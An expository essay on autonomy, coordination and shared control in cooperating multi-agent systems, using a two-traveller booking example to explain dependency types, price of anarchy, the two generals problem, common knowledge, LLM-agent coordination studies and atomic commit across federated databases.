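# Autonomy and Coordination in Cooperating Multi-Agent Systems, and What They Mean for Shared Control

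## What autonomy, coordination and shared control mean

A multi-agent system consists of several programs, or agents, that each choose their own actions and affect one another by those choices. Engineers build them for work that a single program cannot do well, usually because the knowledge is spread across many places or the parts belong to different owners. The computer scientist Nick Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions* (1993), gives air traffic control and electricity networks as examples, and notes that history or politics can rule out merging separate systems into one. Each agent's freedom to decide lets it use what it alone knows, but also makes its actions hard for the other agents to predict, which matters when their actions depend on each other.

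A trip for two people illustrates the difficulty. Ana and Ben want to meet. Each has an agent that can read its owner's diary and make bookings, and the two agents must get their owners to the same city on the same day. The agents deal with two servers, which are programs that provide a service on request. An airline's server sells seats, and a hotel's server sells rooms. The airline and the hotel are separate companies, so each server follows its own rules. Ana also wants the final say on her travel, so her agent may search and propose but may not commit to anything until she agrees.

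### Agents and their autonomy

Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. For Wooldridge, an intelligent agent must also respond in time to changes around it, take the initiative towards its goals and interact with other agents. The first two requirements can conflict. An agent should drop a plan that can no longer work, but it should not react to changes so readily that it never finishes anything.

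Words like "belief" and "goal" have modest technical meanings in this literature. In one of Wooldridge's designs, the agent's beliefs are database entries, such as one recording that valve 221 is open. The entry can be wrong if a sensor failed or somebody has since closed the valve. A goal is a state of affairs that the program selects actions to bring about.

Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, observed that most definitions of an agent rely on autonomy, but that researchers had still not agreed on what it means. Specifying what the agent has the power to decide resolves much of the disagreement. An agent might decide which goals to pursue, which requests to accept, or how to do a task it has taken on, and it can have one of these powers without the others.

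Power over goals is the most demanding of them. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from motivations, which are standing preferences that don't describe anything to achieve. In their example, the motivation of greed may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. On this view autonomy has no degrees, since a program either can generate goals or cannot. Ana's agent would not qualify if it only pursued goals that Ana gave it. Luck and colleagues would still call it an agent, because it adopts a goal and serves it, but they would not call it autonomous.

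Wooldridge distinguishes agents from objects, the building blocks of much ordinary software, by their power over requests. Any other part of the program with access to an object's operation can trigger it at any time, and the object cannot refuse. This causes no trouble when one team designs all the objects for one purpose. Programs from different organisations cannot be assumed to share a purpose, so one agent can only ask another to act, and the agent that receives the request decides whether to do so. Wooldridge repeats a slogan for the difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The airline's server has this kind of autonomy if it can turn down a booking under its own rules, even though it has never generated a goal.

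Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), distinguish closed delegation, in which the client specifies every action, from open delegation, in which the client names a result and leaves the steps to the agent. "Buy a seat on the 9.10 flight" is closed, or nearly so, while "Get me there before lunch" is open. The open request gives Ana's agent what they call discretion, meaning that the agent now makes some of the decisions about the task. They stress that clients delegate openly not just to save themselves trouble, but often because they could not spell out the right steps, which depend on local facts that change by the hour, such as which flights still have seats. However, an agent with more room to choose is more likely to deliver something the client did not expect.

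For the study of coordination, it makes sense to define autonomy broadly, as an agent's power to decide which goals to pursue, which requests to accept and how to act. The narrow definition in terms of goals may be better philosophy, but it would exclude the airline's server, which can ruin the trip by refusing a request, whether or not it has motivations. Weigand and Dignum take a similar view in *I am autonomous, you are autonomous*. They assume that agents are autonomous, which is reasonable in electronic commerce, and are more interested in how other agents can cope with that autonomy.

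The wide definition needs refining because autonomy is relational. As Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) point out in *Founding Autonomy*, an agent is autonomous from somebody, with regard to some goal or resource. Ana's agent may be autonomous from Ben's agent in choosing an airline, but not from Ana on price. Some researchers equate autonomy with independence, so that an agent loses autonomy whenever it needs help. Luck and colleagues resist this definition but accept independence as a practical, measurable stand-in for autonomy. They seem right to distinguish the two. Ana's agent depends on an airline to get her anywhere, but it still decides which airline to ask and whether to take the offer.

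### Coordination and cooperation

An agent coordinates with others when it chooses its actions to fit with what they do or will do. Jennings describes coordination as a process in which an agent reasons about its own possible actions and the actions it anticipates from others. If that is right, coordination happens when the agent chooses its actions, and someone who sees only the resulting behaviour may not be able to tell whether it took place.

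Jennings argues the point with two cases from the philosopher John Searle. In the first, people are sitting in a park when a sudden downpour sends them all running to a tree in the middle, the only shelter. Each runs to stay dry. They may well notice the others running and know why, but this doesn't affect what they do. In the second, the people are dancers whose choreography calls for them to converge on the tree. They make exactly the same movements as the strangers, but the dancers' behaviour is coordinated because each goes to the tree as part of performing the dance together.

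The strangers may be more coordinated than Jennings suggests. *Shared Agency*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on acting together, points out that people running for shelter tend not to collide. This is a fair correction, and it shows that coordination can apply to some of a person's choices and not others. The strangers adjust their paths to one another, but each picks a destination alone. One can test whether a choice is coordinated by asking whether it would change if the others acted differently. If everyone else ran to the bandstand, a stranger would still run to the tree as long as it kept the rain off, whereas a dancer would have a reason to follow the others.

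Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction. Jennings imagines a robot that sees a second robot heading for exit 2, concludes that it will leave that way, and therefore takes exit 1. But the second robot is only fetching something near exit 2 and intends to leave by exit 1, so the two end up at the same exit. An observer would call that a failure to coordinate, yet the first robot did take the second's expected action into account, based on a false belief about what the second robot would do.

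Suppose Ana and Ben both land in the same city on Thursday. Their agents may have arranged this, or Ana and Ben may both have been invited to the same trade fair, without their agents ever exchanging a message. The bookings look the same either way. But if Ben's flight moves to Friday, Ana's agent has a reason to look at her booking again only if the agents arranged the trips together. Jennings concludes that one should study coordination by examining the agents' internal states, meaning their beliefs, goals and commitments (pledges on which others can base their plans). This matters to anyone who has to rely on such a system, because matching results give little assurance that the agents' actions will still match when circumstances change.

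Agents cooperate when they work towards a shared goal, but they can coordinate without one. Nwana, Lee and Jennings (1996) illustrate the difference in *Co-ordination in software agent systems*. If someone runs towards you and you step out of the way, you have coordinated your action with the runner's, but nobody would say you were cooperating. Nwana et al. also class competition as a form of coordination between antagonists.

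Cooperation does not guarantee coordination either. Nwana and colleagues explain that cooperative agents still need accurate models of each other, and that wrong models can lead to incoherent behaviour. Ana's agent might switch to Thursday because Ben prefers it, just as Ben's agent switches to Wednesday because Ana prefers it. Both agents acted for the shared goal, but Ana and Ben would miss each other by a day. The agents do not cooperate in this sense with the airline's server, which does not share the goal of having Ana and Ben meet, though they must still fit their actions to its rules.

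### Shared control

Coordination concerns how actions fit together, whereas control concerns who has the right to decide on them. Under shared control, two or more parties, whether agents or people, have the right to make decisions about the same activity. For example, Ana shares control of her travel with her agent, which has the right to search and propose options, while she has the right to approve or refuse them. Ben has no rights over her flights, though his plans depend on them.

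One way to make this precise is to measure each party's share in a decision. Luck and colleagues summarise Barber and Martin's 1999 scheme for doing this. An agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, whether only for itself or for others too. An agent that must reach a consensus has less, in proportion to the number of agents involved. An agent that takes no part in the decision and acts on command has the least. The scheme lets a designer represent autonomy explicitly and adjust it. However, it fits Ana's arrangement badly, because she and her agent hold different kinds of rights. Ana can veto any booking, but if her agent shows her only three flights out of forty, it has already made most of the choice, and her veto can't bring back the other thirty-seven.

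Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" more narrowly, to mean checking whether a delegated action has succeeded. The client may keep that check, pass it to the agent that does the work, give it to a third party or drop it. Checking can be separated from deciding. Ana might let her agent choose the flight but read the confirmation herself, or she might approve the flight and never check whether the airline issued a ticket.

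Ana's wish for the last word also affects other people. When Ben's agent asks whether she is coming on Thursday, her agent has no authority to say yes and can only report that it has proposed Thursday to her. Ben's agent must then either wait and risk a higher fare, or buy a ticket for a day that Ana may reject. An arrangement that makes sense between Ana and her agent therefore makes the agent less dependable for the agents that work with it. Some designs reduce this problem by letting the right to decide move between person and agent as the work goes on, which researchers call adjustable autonomy.

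### The vocabulary and today's agents

Researchers worked out these terms for programs whose beliefs, goals and plans a designer had written down explicitly. Many current agents run on large language models instead, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare the two generations in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. The older agents exchanged messages in formal languages, with a label on each message to show whether it was, say, a request or a piece of information. Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary sentences, and the receiver has to infer the purpose. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this change as a move from exchanging states to reasoning about meaning. Coordination can then arise from conversation alone. If one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, another can infer that it should leave them alone. This requires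 no protocol fixed beforehand, but Bădică and colleagues stress that it also comes with no formal guarantee. Goals and rules often arrive as text in a prompt, and the same prompt may produce different behaviour on different occasions. The meaning of "autonomy" has shifted too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent's level of autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, which doesn't cover whether the agent may refuse another agent's request. The move to language models also affects the case of the dancers, because Jennings's advice to look inside the agent has become much harder to follow. Engineers could open an older agent's database and read its goals, but a language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights.

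### A mixed blessing

Jain, Aparicio and Singh (1999), in *Agents for Process Coherence in Virtual Enterprises*, call autonomy "a mixed blessing" at first sight. In their supply chain example, each company is represented by an agent. The companies are independent, so it is natural to model them as autonomous, but the chain would break if each behaved arbitrarily. For Jain and colleagues, the task is "to maximize freedom without letting the system devolve into chaos".

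Jennings gives engineering reasons against solving this problem by putting one program in charge of everything. Keeping a single controller informed of all that the others do would swamp the communication channels, and the rest of the system would be useless if the controller failed. Nwana and colleagues make the same point about people, noting that the chairman of BT, the British telephone company, could not follow in detail what its 130,000 employees were doing. In Ana and Ben's case, a single controller would be ruled out before communication limits mattered, because the airline will not let somebody else's program run its seat sales and Ana will not let the airline run her diary.

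The problem first arose in earlier programs and remains in systems of language-model agents. According to *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026), designers of these systems must trade off global control, individual autonomy and the efficiency of coordination, and the right balance depends on the task.

The formula of Jain and colleagues does not specify whose freedom the designer should maximise. If the airline's server may release a reserved seat at any moment, the airline gains freedom and Ana's agent loses the freedom to wait for her answer. If the server must hold the seat for a day, the airline loses freedom instead. There is no obvious common scale for these gains and losses. Jain and colleagues rely on commitments that agents enter voluntarily and can later cancel or modify, so each party can at least judge for itself what its freedom is worth. A restriction can also benefit the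 agent that accepts it. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that acting within a group reduces an agent's autonomy but may also increase it, by giving the agent powers and resources it would otherwise lack. Ben's agent gives up Wednesday and Friday when it settles on Thursday, but until it chooses a day, Ana's agent has no date to suggest to her.

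## Why independent decisions collide

Ana's and Ben's agents can each make sensible choices and still ruin the trip. They may have conflicting goals, several equally good plans to choose from, or different information. Each problem needs its own remedy, and giving the agents a shared goal solves only the first. Mapping which of one agent's decisions affect another's helps tell the problems apart.

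### Mapping the dependencies

Jennings uses a model called distributed goal search, adapted from work by the computer scientist Victor Lesser. Each agent's task forms a tree with the agent's goal at the top and subgoals below. The agent must achieve every subgoal at an AND branch but only one at an OR branch. It can act directly on the goals at the bottom if it has the necessary resources. The agent searches the tree for a set of actions that achieves the top goal, and it can start before it has worked out the whole tree.

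Jennings adds joint goals, which several agents have decided to pursue as a team. Only individual agents can act, so a joint goal must eventually break down into individual ones. The trip looks like this:

```
Ana and Ben meet (joint goal)
|
+-- AND: Ana is in the city on the day      [Ana's agent]
|     +-- AND: a flight
|     |     +-- OR: Wednesday / Thursday / Friday
|     +-- AND: Ana's approval
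|     +-- AND: a hotel room
|
+-- AND: Ben is in the city on the day      [Ben's agent]
      +-- AND: a flight
      |     +-- OR: Wednesday / Thursday / Friday
      +-- AND: a hotel room
```

The two halves would be separate problems, except that the agents must choose the same day and may compete for a shared resource. If the hotel has only one room left, both agents need it. Jennings points out that providing more of a resource can remove a resource dependency, whereas a dependency between goals follows from the situation itself. A second free room would end the competition for rooms, but Ana and Ben still couldn't meet if she came on Wednesday and he came on Thursday.

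Jennings also classifies dependencies by strength and direction. A dependency is strong if one goal cannot succeed without the other, and weak if the other merely helps. It is one-way if only one agent's goal is affected, and two-way if both are.

| | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Ana's agent cannot book until Ana approves. | Ana's and Ben's travel days must match. |
| **Weak** | Ben's agent finds a cheap hotel, which saves Ana's agent a search. | Each agent can save the other time by reporting which flights are full. |

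What agents must do about a dependency depends on its type. With a strong one-way dependency, they must act in the right order. In an example from Nwana and colleagues, two agents build a tower of blocks, and one must put block B on block C before the other can put A on top. With a strong two-way dependency, the agents must reach an agreement, because whichever settles its own part first restricts the other's choice. With a weak dependency, it may help if an agent reorders its work so that the other gets a useful result early, but nothing fails if it doesn't.

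These labels can change while the agents work. By Jennings's definition, an agent depends strongly on a supplier only if no other supplier can provide the input it needs. Ana's agent depends weakly on each airline while two fly the route, but when one sells out, it depends strongly on the other.

### When goals conflict

Two agents can want "the same thing" in two senses. In an example that Jennings borrows, two agents who both want to cook spaghetti have identical goals, and they might decide to cook it together. If each wants to eat spaghetti, their goals are only parallel, because each wants its own plateful, and they may compete. Clients of a busy server also have parallel goals, since each wants a quick answer to its own request.

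A simple game shows the harm independent decisions can do. It goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, and Roughgarden (2007) analyses it in *Routing Games* as a choice between two roads, but it works equally well with two servers. A large number of clients each have one small request. The steady server always takes one minute. The variable server's delay, in minutes, equals the share of clients that use it, so it takes half a minute if half of them do and a full minute if they all do.

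Each client can see that the variable server is never slower than the steady one and is faster unless every client uses it. So they all choose it and wait a minute. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no client can do better by changing only its own choice.

Somebody who could assign clients to servers would split them. If a share x uses the variable server, the average delay is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x².

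This is lowest when x is one half, which gives an average delay of 3/4 of a minute. Selfish choice gives an average of 1 minute, which is worse by a factor of 4/3. In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this kind of ratio, between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome, to measure what a system loses when nobody coordinates it. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Papadimitriou named it the "price of anarchy" in 2001.

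The even split makes no client worse off than before. Half still wait a minute, and the other half now wait thirty seconds. But the split doesn't last if clients are free to choose their server, because any client at the steady server could cut its wait to about thirty seconds by switching to the other.

Roughgarden proves that a loss of a third is the largest possible in any network where each client is small and delays rise in a straight line with traffic. Real delays often rise more steeply. If the variable server's delay is the tenth power of its share of clients, the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

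When agents choose selfishly, adding a resource can also leave all of them worse off, which complicates Jennings's point that more of a resource removes a resource dependency. Roughgarden describes Braess's paradox, in which drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one leg that always takes an hour and another that takes as many hours as the share of traffic on it. Drivers split evenly, and the journey takes an hour and a half. A new shortcut that takes no time then lets drivers use both variable legs and skip both fixed ones. Every driver has a reason to take it, so the variable legs fill up and everyone's journey takes two hours.

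The remedy for conflicting goals is to change what each agent stands to gain. Roughgarden shows that selfish choices become optimal if each client pays for the extra delay it causes others. In the two-server game, this means adding a charge equivalent to x minutes at the variable server. The delay and charge there then total 2x, which equals the steady server's one-minute delay when half the clients use each server. However, every client still bears the equivalent of a one-minute delay, because it either waits the full minute or waits half a minute and pays for the other half. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the charge, so the clients benefit only if they get the money back.

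When users can't be charged, deliberately slowing a link can help. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga studied rules that add delay to a link based on its traffic in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012). With two parallel links and straight-line delays, a simple rule reduces the worst-case ratio from 4/3 to 5/4, and the best possible rule reduces it to about 1.19, even counting the added delay.

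### When several solutions are equally good

Giving the clients a common goal could also remove the conflict. If each client cares only about the average delay, none of them wants to upset the even split, but something still has to determine which clients go to which server. If each client tosses a coin, a large group will split close to evenly, but a small group may not.

Suppose two robots need to leave a room with two doors, and they will jam if they try the same one. Their goals agree completely, and either way of sending them through different doors works perfectly. But if each picks a door at random, they collide half the time, because two of the four equally likely combinations put them at the same door. If both favour the same door, they collide more often. When each robot goes left with probability p, they collide with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

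*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit on how often agents will all pick different options when they choose independently with the same probabilities. For three robots and three doors, the limit is 2/9. Spare options help a good deal, and two robots with ten doors can pick different ones 9/10 of the time.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou analysed an equivalent case, in which two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two equal links. If both choose at random with equal probability, the busier link carries 1.5 units on average. This is an equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by favouring one link while the other chooses at random. But both would do better on separate links, which would carry 1 unit each. The price of anarchy can therefore include losses from a lack of agreement as well as from selfishness, and a designer can't tell from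 a high figure alone which of them to fix.

Predicting each other's moves doesn't help the robots if they think alike. Each predicts that the other will go left, so both go right and collide, and then both switch to the left. Nwana and colleagues call this kind of situation livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress, as distinct from deadlock, in which they can't act at all.

Agents built on the same language model are prone to collisions. Yuan and colleagues had two of them collect eight coloured balls within ten steps, without exchanging messages. In one version, an agent got a ball only if the other hadn't picked the same one. With the model's randomness turned off, the agents never finished. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the names did not settle which balls belonged to whom. Adding randomness sometimes led the agents to pick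 different balls, but it made them do worse in another version where both had to pick the same ball.

Yuan and colleagues also told the agents to predict each other's moves. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to pick the same ball, which they could do without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the balls. The success rate across all tasks was 71.1% with prediction. It rose to 99.6% when each agent was instead told to work out from the scene whether a target needed one agent or all of them, and then use its role to find its own share.

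Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar pattern when they had thirteen models play single-round games against copies of themselves. Thinking alike helped when the players had to match and hurt when they had to differ. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result in games that rewarded different choices. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium score in nearly all the games. Exact copies with identical information can't beat even odds in the two-doors game, so a model that does must be using some difference between the players, perhaps which one is Player 1. The study did not test the frontier models in teams of two or three, where the smaller ones did much worse.

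The robots need a difference that both can see and a shared rule for using it, such as that the robot with the lower serial number goes left. Without these, one robot could announce which door it is taking.

### When knowledge is local

An announcement works if it is sure to arrive. Jennings notes that agents with complete knowledge of each other and unlimited computing power could coordinate perfectly, but the limits on communication that rule out a single controller also rule this out. Each agent has to act on partial and possibly outdated information, and delays can make agents swing back and forth between options. If messages can get lost, agents can't be completely sure of even a single fact, such as that the trip is on Thursday.

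The proof uses a story that the computer scientist Jim Gray told in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses it in detail. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

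General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived and won't attack yet, so B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A must now confirm the confirmation, and so on. Even though every message arrives, the generals are never ready to attack.

No exchange of messages can get around this. Suppose some plan works once enough messages are delivered, and take the smallest number that is enough. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number can't be zero, because the generals have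 no plan to attack until they communicate.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows how this differs from everyone simply knowing the fact. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second, because each has worked out that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes straight away. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, because neither child knew that the other knew there was any mud.

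The children needed only two layers of knowledge, but Halpern and Moses prove that the generals need infinitely many, and each message that arrives adds at most one. They also prove that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. If the generals share a perfect clock, it can become common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but not that they will attack. Therefore, the only plan that guarantees neither general attacks alone is one in which neither ever attacks.

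Ana's and Ben's agents would be in the same position if their tickets were non-refundable and each agent refused to buy unless it was certain that the other would. Being able to buy at different times wouldn't help, because Halpern and Moses show that, over unreliable links, no plan that sometimes leads to action can guarantee that if one side acts, the other eventually will too.

Reliable delivery isn't enough for common knowledge either, if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. Each further layer of "I know that you know" then takes another second to establish, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so the agents never attain it. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't create new common knowledge. Networked computers still routinely coordinate,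 because most tasks need only something weaker.

One option is to accept a small risk. General A could decide to attack and send three messengers, with B attacking if any of them arrives. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, A attacks alone only once in a thousand times. This works well when messages get lost by accident, but guarding against an opponent who chooses which messages to destroy takes much more communication. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a method for this case in which one general secretly draws a number between 1 and R, the number of rounds of messages, and passes it on. Each general counts how many layers of knowledge they have reached, and attacks only if that count reaches the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the opponent happens to cut them off when just one count has reached the secret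 number, which has a probability of at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that no method can do better, so getting the risk down to 1% takes a hundred rounds.

Agents can also relax the timing. If every message is sure to arrive within a known period, they can guarantee to act within that period of each other. They can also put a time in the message, such as "act on this at noon by your own clock", and their actions will be about as close together as their clocks. This would be enough for Ana and Ben, who need to travel on the same day but don't need to buy their tickets at the same second. If messages always arrive but might take any length of time, the agents can still guarantee that everyone acts eventually, but not by a fixed deadline. That would be little use to Ana's agent if the fare expires at midnight.

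Agents can also act as though they had common knowledge and accept a brief inconsistency. Halpern and Moses give the example of a database spread over several sites, which record a transaction at slightly different moments. The sites' records may differ briefly, which is harmless as long as nobody relies on them to match during that time.

### Why shared goals are not enough

The proof that the two generals can't coordinate holds even though they want exactly the same outcome. The robots' goals don't conflict either. Making agents' goals agree solves the problem of the two servers, where each client gains at the others' expense, but it doesn't help the generals or the robots.

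Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of language-model agents could agree on a number. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a preference among the numbers, and every message arrived. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most of the failed groups ran out of time. For the larger of the two models tested, mentioning that saboteurs might be present reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

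These were small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better. But agents that share a simple rule, such as adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round, would agree immediately. These agents had the goal of agreeing and could communicate reliably, but they had no settled way to choose among equally good answers.

A remedy that suits one problem can be useless for another. Charging for the left-hand door would send both robots to the right. Selfish clients would break a rule that odd-numbered clients must use the steady server, since each could roughly halve its wait by doing so. Better information wouldn't help those clients, because they already know how both servers behave.

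Shared goals make the other remedies easier to apply. An agent that shares the others' goals has no reason to lie about which door it is taking or to break a rule that keeps everyone moving. Agents with conflicting goals may do both, so they need a rule and a reason to follow it.

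## How federated servers limit joint action

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents agree on Thursday, neither has a reason to mislead the other, and every message arrives. They still need seats from the airline and rooms from the hotel, and getting only some of these could be worse than getting none. Whether they can guarantee that they get everything or nothing depends on the rights the two companies keep over their own servers. Database researchers worked on this problem around 1990, when organisations wanted to connect databases that were not designed to work together. They found that some guarantees are impossible unless the servers' owners or their clients give something up.

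### Federations and the kinds of autonomy

*Federated Database Systems for Managing Distributed, Heterogeneous, and Autonomous Databases* (Sheth and Larson, 1990) defines a federated database system as a collection of cooperating databases that stay autonomous and may be of different kinds. The databases cooperate in a weak sense, since they offer a combined service but need not share a goal.

Owners have practical reasons to federate their systems instead of merging them. Schaller, Bukhres and colleagues (1993), in *A Taxonomic and Analytical Survey of Multidatabase Systems*, point out that changing an established system can break the programs that rely on it, and that the organisation that wants the connection may not own the system. They cite the French Teletel network, which gave 1.8 million users access to more than 1,000 separate databases.

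*Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy that a member can keep: design, communication and execution autonomy. Accounts of federations often add association autonomy, the right to decide whether to take part.

| Kind of autonomy | What the owner keeps | What it could mean for the trip |
|---|---|---|
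| **Design** | Its own software and data formats, with no changes to suit the federation | The airline records departure times and the hotel records nights, so somebody has to translate. |
| **Communication** | The choice of what to tell other systems | The hotel's server doesn't tell the airline's server how Ana's booking is going. |
| **Execution** | Control over all work on its own server, including the right to cancel a booking before it is final | The hotel's server can drop Ana's booking halfway through. |
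| **Association** | The choice of whether to join, what to share and when to leave | The hotel can stop taking bookings from outside agents next month. |

Owners keep these rights to different degrees, which Breitbart and colleagues suggest judging by the operations a server accepts from outsiders. An airline, for example, offers outside programs fixed services, such as reserving a seat on a given flight, rather than letting them read and write its records directly. Once a client has sent a request, it can't control when, or whether, the server carries it out. A less autonomous server lets the client submit each read and write separately and choose when to make the results permanent. In general, the more autonomy the servers keep, the harder it is to make their data consistent with one another.

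Federations also differ in who puts the members' data into a common form. In Sheth and Larson's classification, as Schaller and colleagues summarise it, a tightly coupled federation maintains at least one global schema, which is a shared description of the members' data. A loosely coupled federation has none, so users have to reconcile differences themselves, such as lengths recorded in feet in one database and metres in another, or "customers" in one and "clients" in another. Ana's agent could search for flights and rooms through a single catalogue in a tightly coupled federation, but would have to learn both companies' formats in a loosely coupled one.

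*Federated Autonomous Databases* (Prabhakar, Huang and colleagues, 1993) describes a loosely coupled design in which clients could query a database directly or go through a broker-like component that combined several databases. Each database could limit which services it offered to which clients, and could require them to go through the combining component. A common schema makes it easier for Ana's agent to find a flight and a room that match, but it doesn't prevent either server from dropping its half of the booking.

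### Two-phase commit

A database groups operations into transactions. To sell a seat, for instance, the airline's server has to mark it as taken and record who bought it, and it would be a mistake to do only one of these. The server therefore guarantees atomicity, meaning that either every operation in the transaction takes effect or none does. It commits the transaction by making the changes permanent, or aborts it by undoing them. (This is a different sense of "commit" from an agent's pledge.)

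Each server can guarantee atomicity for its own part of the trip. Ana's agent needs the same guarantee across both servers, so that she gets both a seat and a room, or neither. Database researchers call this atomic commit, and the standard method is two-phase commit. One program coordinates the process, and here that can be Ana's agent. The table shows the stages for the hotel's server, which are the same for the airline's.

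| Stage | What happens | Can the hotel's server still abort alone? |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Ana's agent asks for a room, and the server makes the changes provisionally. | Yes |
| **Phase 1: vote** | The agent asks the server to prepare to commit. The server either saves the changes where a crash can't destroy them and votes yes, or votes no. | Yes, until it votes yes |
| **Wait** | The agent collects the votes from both servers. | No |
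| **Phase 2: decision** | If both voted yes, the agent orders both to commit. Otherwise it orders both to abort. | No, it must follow the order |

Raynal and Singhal explain that a participating server can vote no for any reason that prevents it from committing, such as a storage problem or a conflict with another transaction. Once it votes yes, it is "prepared", which means it can no longer abort on its own and must make its changes permanent if told to commit.

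Waiting for the outcome of a joint transaction can be expensive for a server's owner. Suppose the airline's server votes yes and then loses contact with Ana's agent. It can't release the seat, because the agent may already have ordered the hotel's server to commit. It can't complete the sale either, because the hotel's server may have voted no. The server is then blocked, meaning it must hold the seat until contact resumes, and the airline can't sell the seat to anyone else in the meantime.

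According to *The Bad News Theorems*, a communications failure can leave a participant blocked under any possible commit protocol. This is related to the two generals problem, in which neither general can be sure enough of the other to attack. Under two-phase commit, a server waits as long as it takes to learn the decision, so the servers never make opposite decisions, but they finish only if somebody eventually repairs the connection. *Multidatabase atomic commitment protocols* (1993) adds that autonomy can make blocking less acceptable. A company might tolerate blocking between two of its own databases, but an airline has little reason to lose a sale because another company's program crashed.

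Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson (1992), in *Transaction Management Issues in a Failure-Prone Multidatabase System Environment*, argue that a server with full execution autonomy can't take part in two-phase commit. The protocol requires a yes vote to be irrevocable, but execution autonomy lets the server abort at any time before it carries out the commit. In their example, a client buys shares through a stock market's database and pays for them through a bank's. Either database may abort its part for any reason, for example because the client has kept some records locked for too long.

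### The impossibility result

Mullen and Elmagarmid proved in *On the impossibility of atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* (1991) that atomic commit is impossible in general if the servers keep their local autonomy, even if no system ever fails.

The trip shows the idea behind the result, assuming that neither company will change its software, the servers don't coordinate with each other, and each server may abort its part of the trip until it commits. Both servers have done their provisional work, so Ana's agent now has to tell them to commit.

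If the airline's server commits first, the hotel's server can still abort, leaving Ana with a seat but no room. The airline's server can't then abort too, because its sale is already permanent. If the hotel's server commits first, Ana may end up with a room but no seat. Sending both orders at once doesn't help, because one server may abort while its order is on the way, a case that Breitbart and colleagues also describe. To be safe, Ana's agent would need a guarantee, before either server commits, that the other will commit too. A server can guarantee this only by giving up its right to abort, and neither has done so.

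Even when every message arrives and no machine crashes, the agent can't guarantee that the airline's and hotel's servers will either both commit or both abort. This differs from the two generals problem, where coordination fails because messengers might not get through. Better communication would tell the agent sooner that the hotel's server had aborted, but the airline's server might already have committed by then.

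Some transactions avoid this problem. If Ana's agent looks up the hotel's prices but only buys a seat, it changes data on just one server, which can guarantee atomicity by itself. An agent that never tells any server to commit also avoids the problem, but its changes never take effect.

Mullen and Elmagarmid's second result concerns servers that all use strict two-phase locking, a common rule for keeping transactions on one database from interfering with each other. Under this rule, which is separate from two-phase commit, the server locks each item a transaction uses and releases the locks only after the transaction commits or aborts. *On the impossibility of atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* shows that even when every server follows this rule, atomic commit is impossible if a single system failure can occur. The result leaves open the case where nothing fails.

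Locking helps because servers often abort transactions to break a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for something the other has locked. Once Ana's booking has all the locks it needs, it isn't waiting for anything and can't be part of a deadlock. If the hotel's server never aborts for any other reason, the booking is effectively prepared once its operations are finished. But if the hotel's server crashes just after the airline's server has committed, the hotel's server will undo Ana's uncommitted booking and release her locks when it restarts. Another guest can then take the last room before Ana's agent asks again.

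### Changing the servers or restricting the transactions

Mullen states in *Atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* that atomic commit requires either violating the servers' autonomy or restricting the transactions that clients can run.

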